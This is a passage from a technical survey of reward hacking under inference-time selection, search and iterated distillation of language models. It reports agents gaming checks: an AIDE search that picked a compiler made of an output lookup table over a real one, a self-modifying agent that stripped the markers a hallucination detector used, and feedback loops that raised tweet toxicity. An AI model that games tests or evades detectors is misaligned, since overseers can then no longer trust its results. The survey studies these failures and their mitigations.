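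*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the n at which true quality peaks the *hacking threshold*. For example, suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank u, except that the highest-scoring 5% of answers are worthless because they exploit the reward model. Average quality is 0.45 without selection, peaks at 0.62 with n = 4, then falls to 0.39 with n = 16 and 0.07 with n = 50. The average rank of the selected answer keeps rising, from 0.50 without selection to 0.98 with n = 50.

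As n grows, average quality can change direction more than once if quality rises and falls several times as the score increases. Their theorem, which states that average quality changes direction at most once, is therefore too strong as a claim about every possible reward model. A single peak is still natural when a reward model works well on ordinary answers and fails only on the highest-scoring ones.

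A threshold measured on whole answers does not carry over to blocks. Suppose an answer has ten blocks, each with the same 5% chance of a flaw before selection. If any block is flawed, the answer is worthless; otherwise, its quality is the average quality of its blocks. The expected quality is then 0.28 without selection, 0.23 with n = 2 and 0.10 with n = 4. The best n has fallen from four to one, although the scorer is no less accurate on each block than before.

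The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't indicate when the peak has been passed, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also found. But more samples don't always lead to a decline. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), accuracy can keep improving as long as correct answers outnumber incorrect ones at the very highest scores, even if extremely high scores are fairly common.

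### Corrections for whole answers

The main weakness of best-of-n is that n determines both how much computation the program uses and how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to give each answer y the probability

Q(y) = P(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/β )

where r is the estimated reward, β sets the strength of selection, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program estimates λ from a first set of samples, then accepts or rejects answers at random so that the accepted ones follow this formula. Drawing more samples makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't strengthen the selection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the density ratio stays at about 10 or below, much as it would for a quantilizer. An ordinary KL penalty with the same β could allow a ratio of up to about 22,000.

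The pessimistic method was tested on school mathematics problems with the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models and 8,192 samples, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the pessimistic method or slightly better. The pessimistic method therefore helps most when the reward model is poor. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because it used the best β for each test.

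The method treats a complete answer as one option. A program could instead apply it to each block, but the density ratios would multiply again and could reach about 10¹⁰ over ten blocks with the same β.

*Soft best-of-n* makes a smaller change. Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring sample, it chooses among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β·r), where a larger β now means stronger selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proved that, for a fixed β, this approaches the distribution that earns the most reward for its KL divergence as n grows. If rewards lie between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the bound

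KL ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−βR)) )

When βR = 1, this is 0.90 nats for n = 16 and stays below 1 nat for every n. The expression inside the logarithm also limits the density ratio, to about 2.5 for n = 16. Soft selection still compounds, but far more slowly, with a limit of about 7,900 over ten blocks instead of 1.1 trillion.

A developer also has to choose n or β. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds the value at which true quality peaks, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It needs the true scores only once, perhaps from a reward model that takes too much compute for regular use. They also propose drawing a random number of answers each time, equal to one plus a Poisson-distributed number. Under their assumption of evenly distributed scores, this comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence for a given average proxy reward.

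In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Once n reached about 50, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n. In a more realistic test, small reward models were trained on preference labels, some deliberately wrong, and tuning again avoided the decline in true reward. A larger reward model supplied the "true" scores, so the test doesn't show whether people would have liked the answers better. In all of these experiments, selection was among whole answers.

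Three corrections from 2026 also work on whole answers. *Best-of-Tails* estimates how common extreme rewards are for each prompt, then selects more cautiously when they are common. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds pessimism to a single reward model without retraining it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* measures how often the chosen answer wins a direct comparison, and offers a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking by that measure.

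### Corrections during a sequence

There is less evidence about corrections that a program applies many times within one task. The closest test is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. Every five control steps, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator with deliberate errors predicted their results, and the program chose the sequence with the best combined score for progress and safety. An episode could include 40 selections, allowing a total KL divergence of up to 133 nats at n = 75.

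Despite this huge allowance, selection still helped on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator raised it to 49.8%. But safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75 in one group of human-safety tasks where the simulator exaggerated the arm's response. Khattar and colleagues highlighted this group because the effect was strong there.

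A safety filter based on the same simulator would not have solved the problem. In a replay of saved decisions with errors in the predicted object positions, a rule that accepted only movements predicted to be safe chose an unsafe one 95 times when it had five candidates and 161 times when it had 75. Wachi and colleagues describe the same effect in safety filters for language models.

They then applied soft selection to each choice of movements. With 75 candidates, the best setting raised safe completion by more than four percentage points for both kinds of error in the simulated dynamics, but by only about one point for errors in object positions. No setting was best in every case. They also changed the relative weights of progress and safety, using a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026). In the human-safety group, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across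 the other tasks, it hardly helped with one kind of error and made results worse with another.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) describes a way to correct errors while generating images and other continuous outputs, which a model produces by removing noise in stages. When scores at intermediate stages are unreliable, the program can add noise again and retry earlier stages. Under certain conditions, this converges to the distribution that the final reward defines, and the expected number of updates grows only in proportion to the number of stages. The method thus removes the distortion from intermediate scores, but it doesn't correct errors in the final reward.

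## Step-by-step search in reasoning and agent tasks

Keeping the best block of text at each stage, as Mudgal and colleagues did, is a simple form of search. More elaborate methods compare several unfinished answers at once, mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers divide naturally into steps. According to *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), this kind of search brought a 3-billion-parameter model to about the same accuracy as a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems.

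The scores usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM), which is trained to score the intermediate steps of reasoning, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished answer. To train a PRM, developers can pay people to mark each step of many solutions as right or wrong. They can also have the base policy complete the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the correct answer, in which case the PRM learns to estimate the base policy's chance of succeeding from that step.

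### A small search tree

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, called the beam. At each step, the model writes several continuations of each one, the PRM scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring. With a beam of one, this is *greedy search*, the same procedure as best-of-n on blocks. *Tree search* also stores the branches it has set aside, so it can return to them. Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used version, repeatedly completes solutions from different branches and uses the results to choose which branch to explore next.

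Suppose a model can begin a problem in three equally likely ways, A, B and C. A and B each have two equally likely continuations. The PRM estimates the chance of success correctly, except that it adds 0.3 whenever the latest step skips a justification.

| Unfinished solution | Latest step skips a justification | True chance of success | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | Yes | 35% | 0.65 |
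| C | No | 25% | 0.25 |
| A, then A1 | No | 80% | 0.80 |
| A, then A2 | Yes | 40% | 0.70 |
| B, then B1 | No | 45% | 0.45 |
| B, then B2 | Yes | 25% | 0.55 |

Greedy search chooses B and then B2, both because of the same error. It succeeds 25% of the time, while the model without a PRM would succeed 40% of the time.

A beam of two does better because it keeps A and B at the first level, and A1 and A2 at the second. A tree search that always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution also recovers. It tries B first, then returns to A because neither of B's continuations scores above 0.55. But if the model wrote many more steps without justifications, those steps could fill the whole beam.

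### Systematic errors and random noise

A systematic error in the PRM can affect the choice at every level of a search. Suppose one candidate step in ten has a flaw, and the PRM always ranks flawed steps above sound ones. A program that keeps the best of four candidates then chooses a flawed step 34% of the time. Over 100 steps, the base policy produces 10 flaws on average and the program produces 34. If the program instead used the same PRM to choose the best of four complete solutions, the chosen solution would have about 13 flaws on average.

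Random noise does much less damage. Suppose each candidate's PRM score is off by an independent random amount of the same typical size. The winning score will usually be too high, because selection favours upward errors. But a better candidate is still more likely to win than a worse one, so the chosen step is on average at least as good as a random one. This holds at every level, so such noise can waste search effort but can't push the success rate below the base policy's.

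Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, take a more pessimistic view. If correct candidates are better than incorrect ones by Δ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, they calculate that search stops helping beyond about

n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

candidates. With Δ/σ = 2.33, this is 16. But the formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the model writes. If the share of correct candidates stays the same as n grows, the argument above applies, and independent noise can't make a wider search worse than no search.

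Their experiments compared two ways of scoring steps on 5,975 reasoning questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a PRM, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. With *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model itself, accuracy hardly changed for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. These declines are not much larger than their standard errors. If they are real, the most likely cause is a systematic error in the scoring, such as high scores for predictable wording.

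Noise can also cause systematic errors if it is larger for some candidates than for others. For example, if a PRM makes larger errors on unfamiliar steps, the highest score will often go to an unfamiliar step.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) examines the effect of depth. The paper calls an unfinished solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer, and shows that the chances of staying viable multiply from step to step. A greedy search with a 2% chance of going wrong at each step stays viable through ten steps 82% of the time and through 50 steps 36% of the time. This explains why long problems are hard, but it doesn't show that search makes them harder. A model that writes without search also has to stay viable at every step, and its chance of going wrong at each one may be higher.

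*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of an error that grows with length. A model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the aim is to sample evenly from those without a c. The scorer correctly rules out c but overrates any string that ends in a. The program chooses each letter with a probability proportional to the score of the resulting string. If the scorer overrates strings ending in a by 10%, the program writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, this adds 2.4 to the expected number of a's, about half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters, it adds 238, almost five standard deviations, and the program's output hardly overlaps with the intended distribution.

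This growth happens because the scores at different steps contradict each other. A correct estimate of the chance of success always equals the average of the estimates one step later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. Suppose a flawed scorer V also has this property. Then the probability of a complete answer y with steps y₁, y₂ and so on is

Q(y) = P(y) · V(y₁)/V(start) · V(y₁y₂)/V(y₁) · … = P(y) · V(y)/V(start)

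The intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the error in the final score relative to the score at the start. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error then doesn't grow with length. Sampling step by step from such a scorer amounts to a single selection among whole answers, as in Kolb's proposal. But a PRM trained to predict each score separately may not be consistent, and the scores don't cancel if the program always keeps the highest-scoring step.

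### What happens as the search grows

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They first tried a PRM trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-n easily exploited its errors on PaLM 2's solutions. They then trained another PRM using completions generated from each step of PaLM 2's own solutions.

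With a small budget, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. As the budget rose towards 256 solutions per problem, its lead shrank, and it often fell behind. Best-of-n in this comparison also benefited from voting, because it added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer.

On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search consistently outperformed best-of-n on moderately hard problems, and neither method achieved much on the hardest ones. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64.

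Beam search exploited the PRM in some of its solutions, which ended in repetitive steps with little content or consisted of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues also tried *lookahead search*, which writes up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods with the same total computation, perhaps partly because each lookahead used computation that could have produced more candidates.

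Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with two other models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct, and compared PRM-guided beam search with generating the same number of independent solutions. On school-level problems, beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, it ended nearly 30 points behind.

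Search did worst on the hardest problems, where it should have been most useful. On the hardest level of MATH, DeepSeekMath with a PRM started 2.5 points ahead and ended 37.8 points behind. Part of this deficit comes from lost variety, since the solutions in a beam often share their first steps. But Yu and colleagues also found selection errors when they traced failed searches guided by another type of scorer, which estimates the chance of a correct final answer. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the model had written at least one viable candidate at some step, but the program discarded all the viable ones.

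They then replaced the strict ranking with a random choice that favours high scores. This raised the program's chance of keeping a viable candidate by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On MATH, the gain was largest when the choice was almost uniformly random. Independent noise can't make a ranking worse than a random choice, so the scorer's errors must have been systematic, perhaps because it gave high scores to groups of similar candidates that shared the same mistake.

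Better models and PRMs haven't removed the problem. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with its own PRM on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 solved 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences weren't significant, though the two search methods generated considerably more text. Greedy search did significantly worse than best-of-8, and raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the model sometimes wrote a correct solution that the PRM failed to rank first.

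Cinquin and colleagues attribute the results to unreliable scores for early steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect PRM's scores would correlate somewhat less with correctness at early steps, because more of the outcome is still undecided. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best search method depends on which PRM guides it. A failure with one PRM therefore doesn't rule out success with another.

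### Random selection and backtracking

Greedy and beam search treat the highest score as correct. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *particle filtering*, a statistical method that treats scores as uncertain evidence. The program keeps N unfinished solutions. After each step, it draws N times from this group, favoring higher scores, and extends each solution it draws. A high-scoring solution may be drawn several times, and a low-scoring one may still survive.

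The table shows the percentage of the same 500 MATH problems that each method solved. All methods except the first generated 64 solutions. DVTS is a form of beam search that runs several separate trees in parallel.

| Model | One solution | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
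| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering needed between a sixteenth and a quarter as many solutions as DVTS to reach the same accuracy. Randomness may not account for all of the gain. Puri and colleagues also tested several ways of scoring an unfinished solution, and the choice made a clear difference.

Like soft best-of-n, particle filtering still compounds over repeated rounds. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the chance of selecting an unfinished solution is proportional to e^score, twenty rounds could make that solution up to 485 million times as common.

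Joo and Klabjan keep the selection deterministic but encourage variety. Their method subtracts a penalty from the total score of the solutions in the beam, and the penalty is larger when the solutions resemble each other. Suppose two nearly identical solutions score 0.70 and 0.68, and an unrelated one scores 0.60. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the similar pair scores 1.38 − 0.2 × 2 ≈ 0.98, while the first and third together score 1.30 − 0.2 × √2 ≈ 1.02. The method keeps the first and third, so solutions affected by the same error are less likely to fill the beam. It improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

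VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, lets the program delete steps. It moves at random through the tree of possible answers. At each point it can add a step, with probability proportional to the step's base probability times its score, or remove the last step, with probability proportional to the current score. An overrated step may lead into a bad branch, but the program can back out.

If an exact check scores the finished answers, VGB comes as close as desired to the intended distribution, even if every intermediate score is wrong by a constant factor. In the long run, how often VGB visits a finished answer depends only on the answer's base probability and final score, so errors in the intermediate scores affect only how long VGB takes to approach the intended distribution. VGB needs extra computation, which grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with its square in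 an improved version. When Rohatgi and colleagues trained scorers for the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the intended distribution than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.

### Agents that respond to feedback

An agent that acts in the world can use the results of one attempt to improve the next, without any training. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, had language models repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement. Engagement rose over the rounds, but so did toxicity. Nobody had asked for toxic tweets, but provocative tweets attract attention, so each rewrite could be a little more provocative than the last.

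Coding agents work in a similar loop when they write a program, run the tests and revise it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, without adding requirements. The difference between the two pass rates shows how far the visible tests overstate the quality of a program.

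The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked alone but didn't share information. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference program. But larger programs also have more features to combine, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of repeated selection.

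Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap across rounds of revision. It never disappeared, and in several setups it widened, especially among the worst cases. A wider gap doesn't always mean a worse program, since the visible score can rise while the hidden one stays the same.

In one case, however, selection clearly replaced a better program with a worse one. A tree search called AIDE was used to produce a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It found a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later found and selected a program that looked up the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

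Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and stronger models generally had smaller gaps. The main agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have surpassed both, so the gaps may be smaller today.

A search can also select among the agents themselves. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system tests the new versions on programming tasks and stores them in an archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions. Weaker agents also have some chance of becoming parents. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

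After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. In a separate run, the score on 50 tasks from another benchmark, Polyglot, rose from 14% to 38%. On the whole of Polyglot, the same agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, which is still a large improvement but nearly a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks. Chance can explain much of the difference, because a score based on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points and choosing the best-scoring agent favours lucky scores. The agent developed on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, to 28.9%, although its search had never used those tasks.

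A side experiment led to more deliberate gaming. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used their tools. One agent earned a high score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. The paper warns that the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

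### More steps or just more computation?

These results show that search often exploits errors in its scores. They are weaker evidence that mild selection becomes strong when an agent repeats it, because most of the studies varied the number of candidates rather than the number of steps.

| Study | What varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Total budget and difficulty | Search led at first, then often fell behind |
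| Yu and colleagues | Number of paths and candidates | Search led at first, then fell behind |
| Dalal and colleagues | Beam width, from 1 to 4 | Gains with a PRM, none with perplexity |
| Puri and colleagues | Number of unfinished solutions | Accuracy rose with the budget |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | Length of the answer | Backtracking helped more on longer answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rounds of revision and size of task | The gap persisted and sometimes widened |

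Switching from best-of-n to greedy search increases the number of selections from one to many, but it also replaces scores for finished solutions with less reliable scores for unfinished ones. Either change could explain a worse result. Zhao and colleagues followed successive rounds directly, but each round also gave the agent more computation and more feedback.

The three-letter task gives the clearest evidence because its length can change while everything else stays simple. A better test for realistic reasoning tasks would keep the model, the PRM and the number of candidates per selection fixed, and compare selecting after every step, after every fifth step and only at the end. Measuring the KL divergence too would show whether the harm increases with the total amount of selection.

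### When an exact check is available

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. Errors in a PRM can therefore slow a search, but they can't get an invalid proof accepted, however long the search runs. However, the checker doesn't verify that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

Yu and colleagues point out that with an exact checker, success depends on coverage, meaning whether the search produces at least one correct solution, because the checker will recognize it. More independent attempts can then only help. But a flawed process reward model (PRM) can still discard every promising branch before a proof is finished and checked, and in their experiments this made large beam searches less effective than independent attempts. Backtracking reduces this risk because a low intermediate score delays work on a branch without permanently ruling it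 out.

Software tests are seldom exact in this sense, because a program can pass a finite set of tests and still fail on other inputs. Adding tests sometimes helps. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of conflicting demands.

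## Selecting outputs and retraining on them, round after round

A search must be run again for every new problem. Developers can avoid this repetition by *distillation*, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs that a selection procedure picked. The new model can then give an answer of similar quality in one attempt. It can also generate the next set of candidates for the procedure to select from, so each new round of training starts from a distribution that has already been through selection.

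### Repetition with a fixed score

If u is again an answer's rank among the base policy's answers, from 0 to 1, the best of n draws ranks below u with probability uⁿ. If a model learns to reproduce these winners exactly, the best of n draws from that model ranks below u with probability

(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²)

If each round's best-of-n outputs are distilled perfectly into the next model, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-n² on the original model, and k rounds are equivalent to a single best-of-n^k. Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one round of best-of-1,024, but they take 20 draws per prompt instead of 1,024.

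Distillation thus removes the limit that sampling places on selection among whole answers. Twenty rounds of best-of-4 take 80 draws per prompt and allow a density ratio of about 1.1 trillion, the same as choosing the best of 16 continuations in each of ten blocks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, objects that quantilizing is uncompetitive because it takes about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits of optimization. A commenter suggested that training a student model on the filtered data might avoid the need for so many samples. This works, since ten rounds of best-of-2 gain about ten bits with 20 draws per prompt, plus the training. But the guarantee weakens as much as if the developer had drawn all 1,024 samples that ten bits would otherwise require.

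Repeated quantilization compounds in the same way. Taking the top fraction q twice leaves the top q² of the original distribution, so k rounds can multiply the expected damage by up to q^(−k). The table shows the results of repeatedly applying a 0.2-quantilizer to the teaching plans from the first example, where stealing the exam paper does 1,000 units of damage.

| Round | Steal the exam paper | Drill past papers | Practice tests | Expected damage |
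|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1% | 7% | 12% | 10 |
| 1 | 5% | 35% | 60% | 50 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 250 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |

After three rounds, the quantilizer has become a maximizer. The formula allows theft to become up to 125 times as likely, but theft started at 1%, so its probability can't rise more than 100-fold.

Training with a KL penalty also compounds. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to P(a)·e^(r(a)/β), where r is the reward. If each round uses the previous round's result as its new P, the exponents add up:

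P(a) · e^(r(a)/β) · e^(r(a)/β) · … = P(a) · e^(k·r(a)/β)

Running k rounds with a penalty of β produces the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/k. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The better answer's probability rises to 73% after one round and 99.3% after five.

Best-of-n strengthens faster than this because each round compares answers with better ones than the round before. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that best-of-n maximizes a KL-penalized objective in which the reward is the logarithm of u and the penalty weight is 1/(n − 1). Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore reduce the penalty weight from 1/3 to 1/1,023, whereas five rounds with a fixed reward would only divide it by five.

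The divergence between successive rounds can be a misleading guide to the total divergence from the original model. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model 0.64 nats from its predecessor, which adds up to 3.2 nats over five rounds, but the final model is 5.9 nats from the original. The chain rule doesn't apply here because the answers that the first round made likelier are far more common in the final model than they were after that round. The discrepancy grows as the rounds get smaller, and a thousand equal rounds that produced the same final model would add up to only 0.024 nats. A developer who checks that every update is small therefore learns very little about the total. For quantilizers, the sum equals the total exactly, because all the answers that survive a given round have the same density ratio in that round.

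### Where the identities fail

These results require a student that copies the selected distribution exactly and a score that never changes.

Real training uses a limited number of samples, so most runs contain less of a rare dangerous answer than the formula predicts and a few contain much more, though the average is the same. Suppose a developer draws 4,000 answers to one prompt and trains on the best of every four. If the highest-scoring answer is a dangerous one with a base probability of one in a million, it has only a 0.4% chance of turning up. When it does, it wins its group and makes up one in a thousand of the training examples. Averaged over many runs, its share is four in a million, as the formula predicts, but nearly all of that risk falls on about one run in 250.

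Students also generalize, so they can give some probability to outputs the base policy would never produce. If imperfect copying in the first round gives an exploit a probability of 0.01%, and the exploit has the highest score, four more rounds of best-of-4 raise that probability to 2.5%. No multiple of the base probability bounds this, because the base probability was zero. A student that learns only part of what each round selected will instead change less than the formula predicts.

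If the score changes between rounds, the identity no longer holds, but the upper limit still does. Each round of best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so after k rounds the density ratio still can't exceed n^k. It reaches that limit only if the same answers win every round. When the developer corrects an error in the score, later rounds quickly undo the damage. Suppose an exploit has reached 4% of outputs and the corrected score ranks it last. Best-of-4 then returns it only when all four draws are exploits, which happens about once in 390,000 tries.

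### A moving anchor

BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), from Google DeepMind, uses the n^k identity to train a language model to match best-of-N with a single sample. Training directly towards a large N requires many samples and magnifies errors in the estimated ranks, and too large an N eventually over-optimizes the reward model. The iterative version therefore trains the model towards best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an *anchor*, which starts as the original model. The current model periodically becomes the new anchor.

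Sessa and colleagues compared the two versions on a summarization task. With N fixed at 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller N. With a moving anchor, updated every 1,000 training steps, the reward kept rising, and it was about the same for a given KL divergence as with a fixed N. This is consistent with the identity, which implies that the moving anchor follows the same path as best-of-N with ever larger N.

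The practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws three answers per prompt, one from the current model and two from the anchor. It trains the model to imitate the better anchor answer, and penalizes the model's own answer if it scores below both. The anchor moves a small part of the way towards the current model at every step. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, moving the anchor gradually earned the same reward as updating it every 50 steps, and the model ended closer to the original. An extra penalty for moving away from the anchor slowed the drift further but did not limit the total, just as a KL penalty does not if its reference model is periodically reset.

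The KL divergence from the original model grew steadily during training. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats once N is large, so steady growth in divergence corresponds to exponential growth in N. Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose a penalty strength beforehand. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee, because only the decision to stop training limits the divergence.

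The reward curves can't show when to stop training, since they come from the reward model that guided it. Some outside evidence suggests that the developers stopped in time. They used J-BOND for the openly available Gemma 1.1 models, and the 7-billion-parameter version did better than a comparable Mistral model in tests of safety and instruction following.

Programs that play board games succeed through this kind of compounding. In *expert iteration*, a search guided by a neural network finds better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next search. DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess this way. Because the rules of chess determine who has won, the final score contains no errors for repetition to amplify. Nobody wants the program to stay close to its first policy either, since that policy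 played at random.

### Models retrained on what people chose

Compounding can also happen without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures for each request, and they pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset consists of these chosen pictures, and developers may train later models on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if this continues for many generations of models.

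In this model, a user sees K random outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the user's reward for that output. The next model learns the distribution of chosen outputs, and the cycle repeats. One round can make an output at most K times as likely, so with K = 4, ten rounds could make it up to about a million times as likely. When K is very large, t rounds are equivalent to training once to maximize r with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, even though nobody has written down a reward or trained a reward model.

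Write R for e^r and R* for its highest possible value. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of R by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(R)/R*

where Var(R) is the variance of R among the current model's outputs. As long as some outputs are better liked than others, the average keeps rising. It converges to the maximum, and the variance falls to zero. If outputs with the maximum reward had a positive probability at the start, the model converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. Variety therefore survives only among outputs that people like exactly equally. A picture that is slightly less popular than the favourite disappears as surely as a bad one, though more slowly.

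Ferbach and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures, selected 2,500 and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed towards aeroplanes over ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. This reward did not explicitly favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

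### What the original data changes

Mixing original data into every round can stop the compounding. Let s be the share of the training data that comes from selected outputs, with the rest drawn from the original distribution. If the current model makes no output more than M times as likely as the original distribution does, the next model's density ratio is at most

(1 − s) + s·K·M

If M starts at 1 and s is less than 1/K, M never rises above (1 − s)/(1 − s·K). Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this bound. The calculation also gives a cost factor that holds for any number of rounds, which the table shows for a choice among four outputs.

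| Share of selected outputs in the training data | Highest possible cost factor |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 24% | 19 |
| 25% or more | No fixed limit |

Raising the share of selected outputs in the data past the 25% threshold has a large effect. Suppose an output starts with a probability of one in a million, and users choose it whenever they see it. If selected outputs make up 20% of the data, its probability never exceeds four in a million. If they make up a third, its probability grows by a factor of more than 4/3 each round while it remains rare, and it eventually accounts for about 19% of the model's outputs.

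In the CIFAR-10 experiment with mixed data, selected pictures made up a third of the data. The proportions of the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. This is more stability than the theory guarantees, because the theorem covers a one-third share only when users choose between two outputs. But the experiment tracked only ten common classes, so it provides little evidence about what happens to a one-in-a-million picture.

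The table applies regardless of why people choose as they do, so it also covers malicious choices. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with attackers who manipulated the selection, and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

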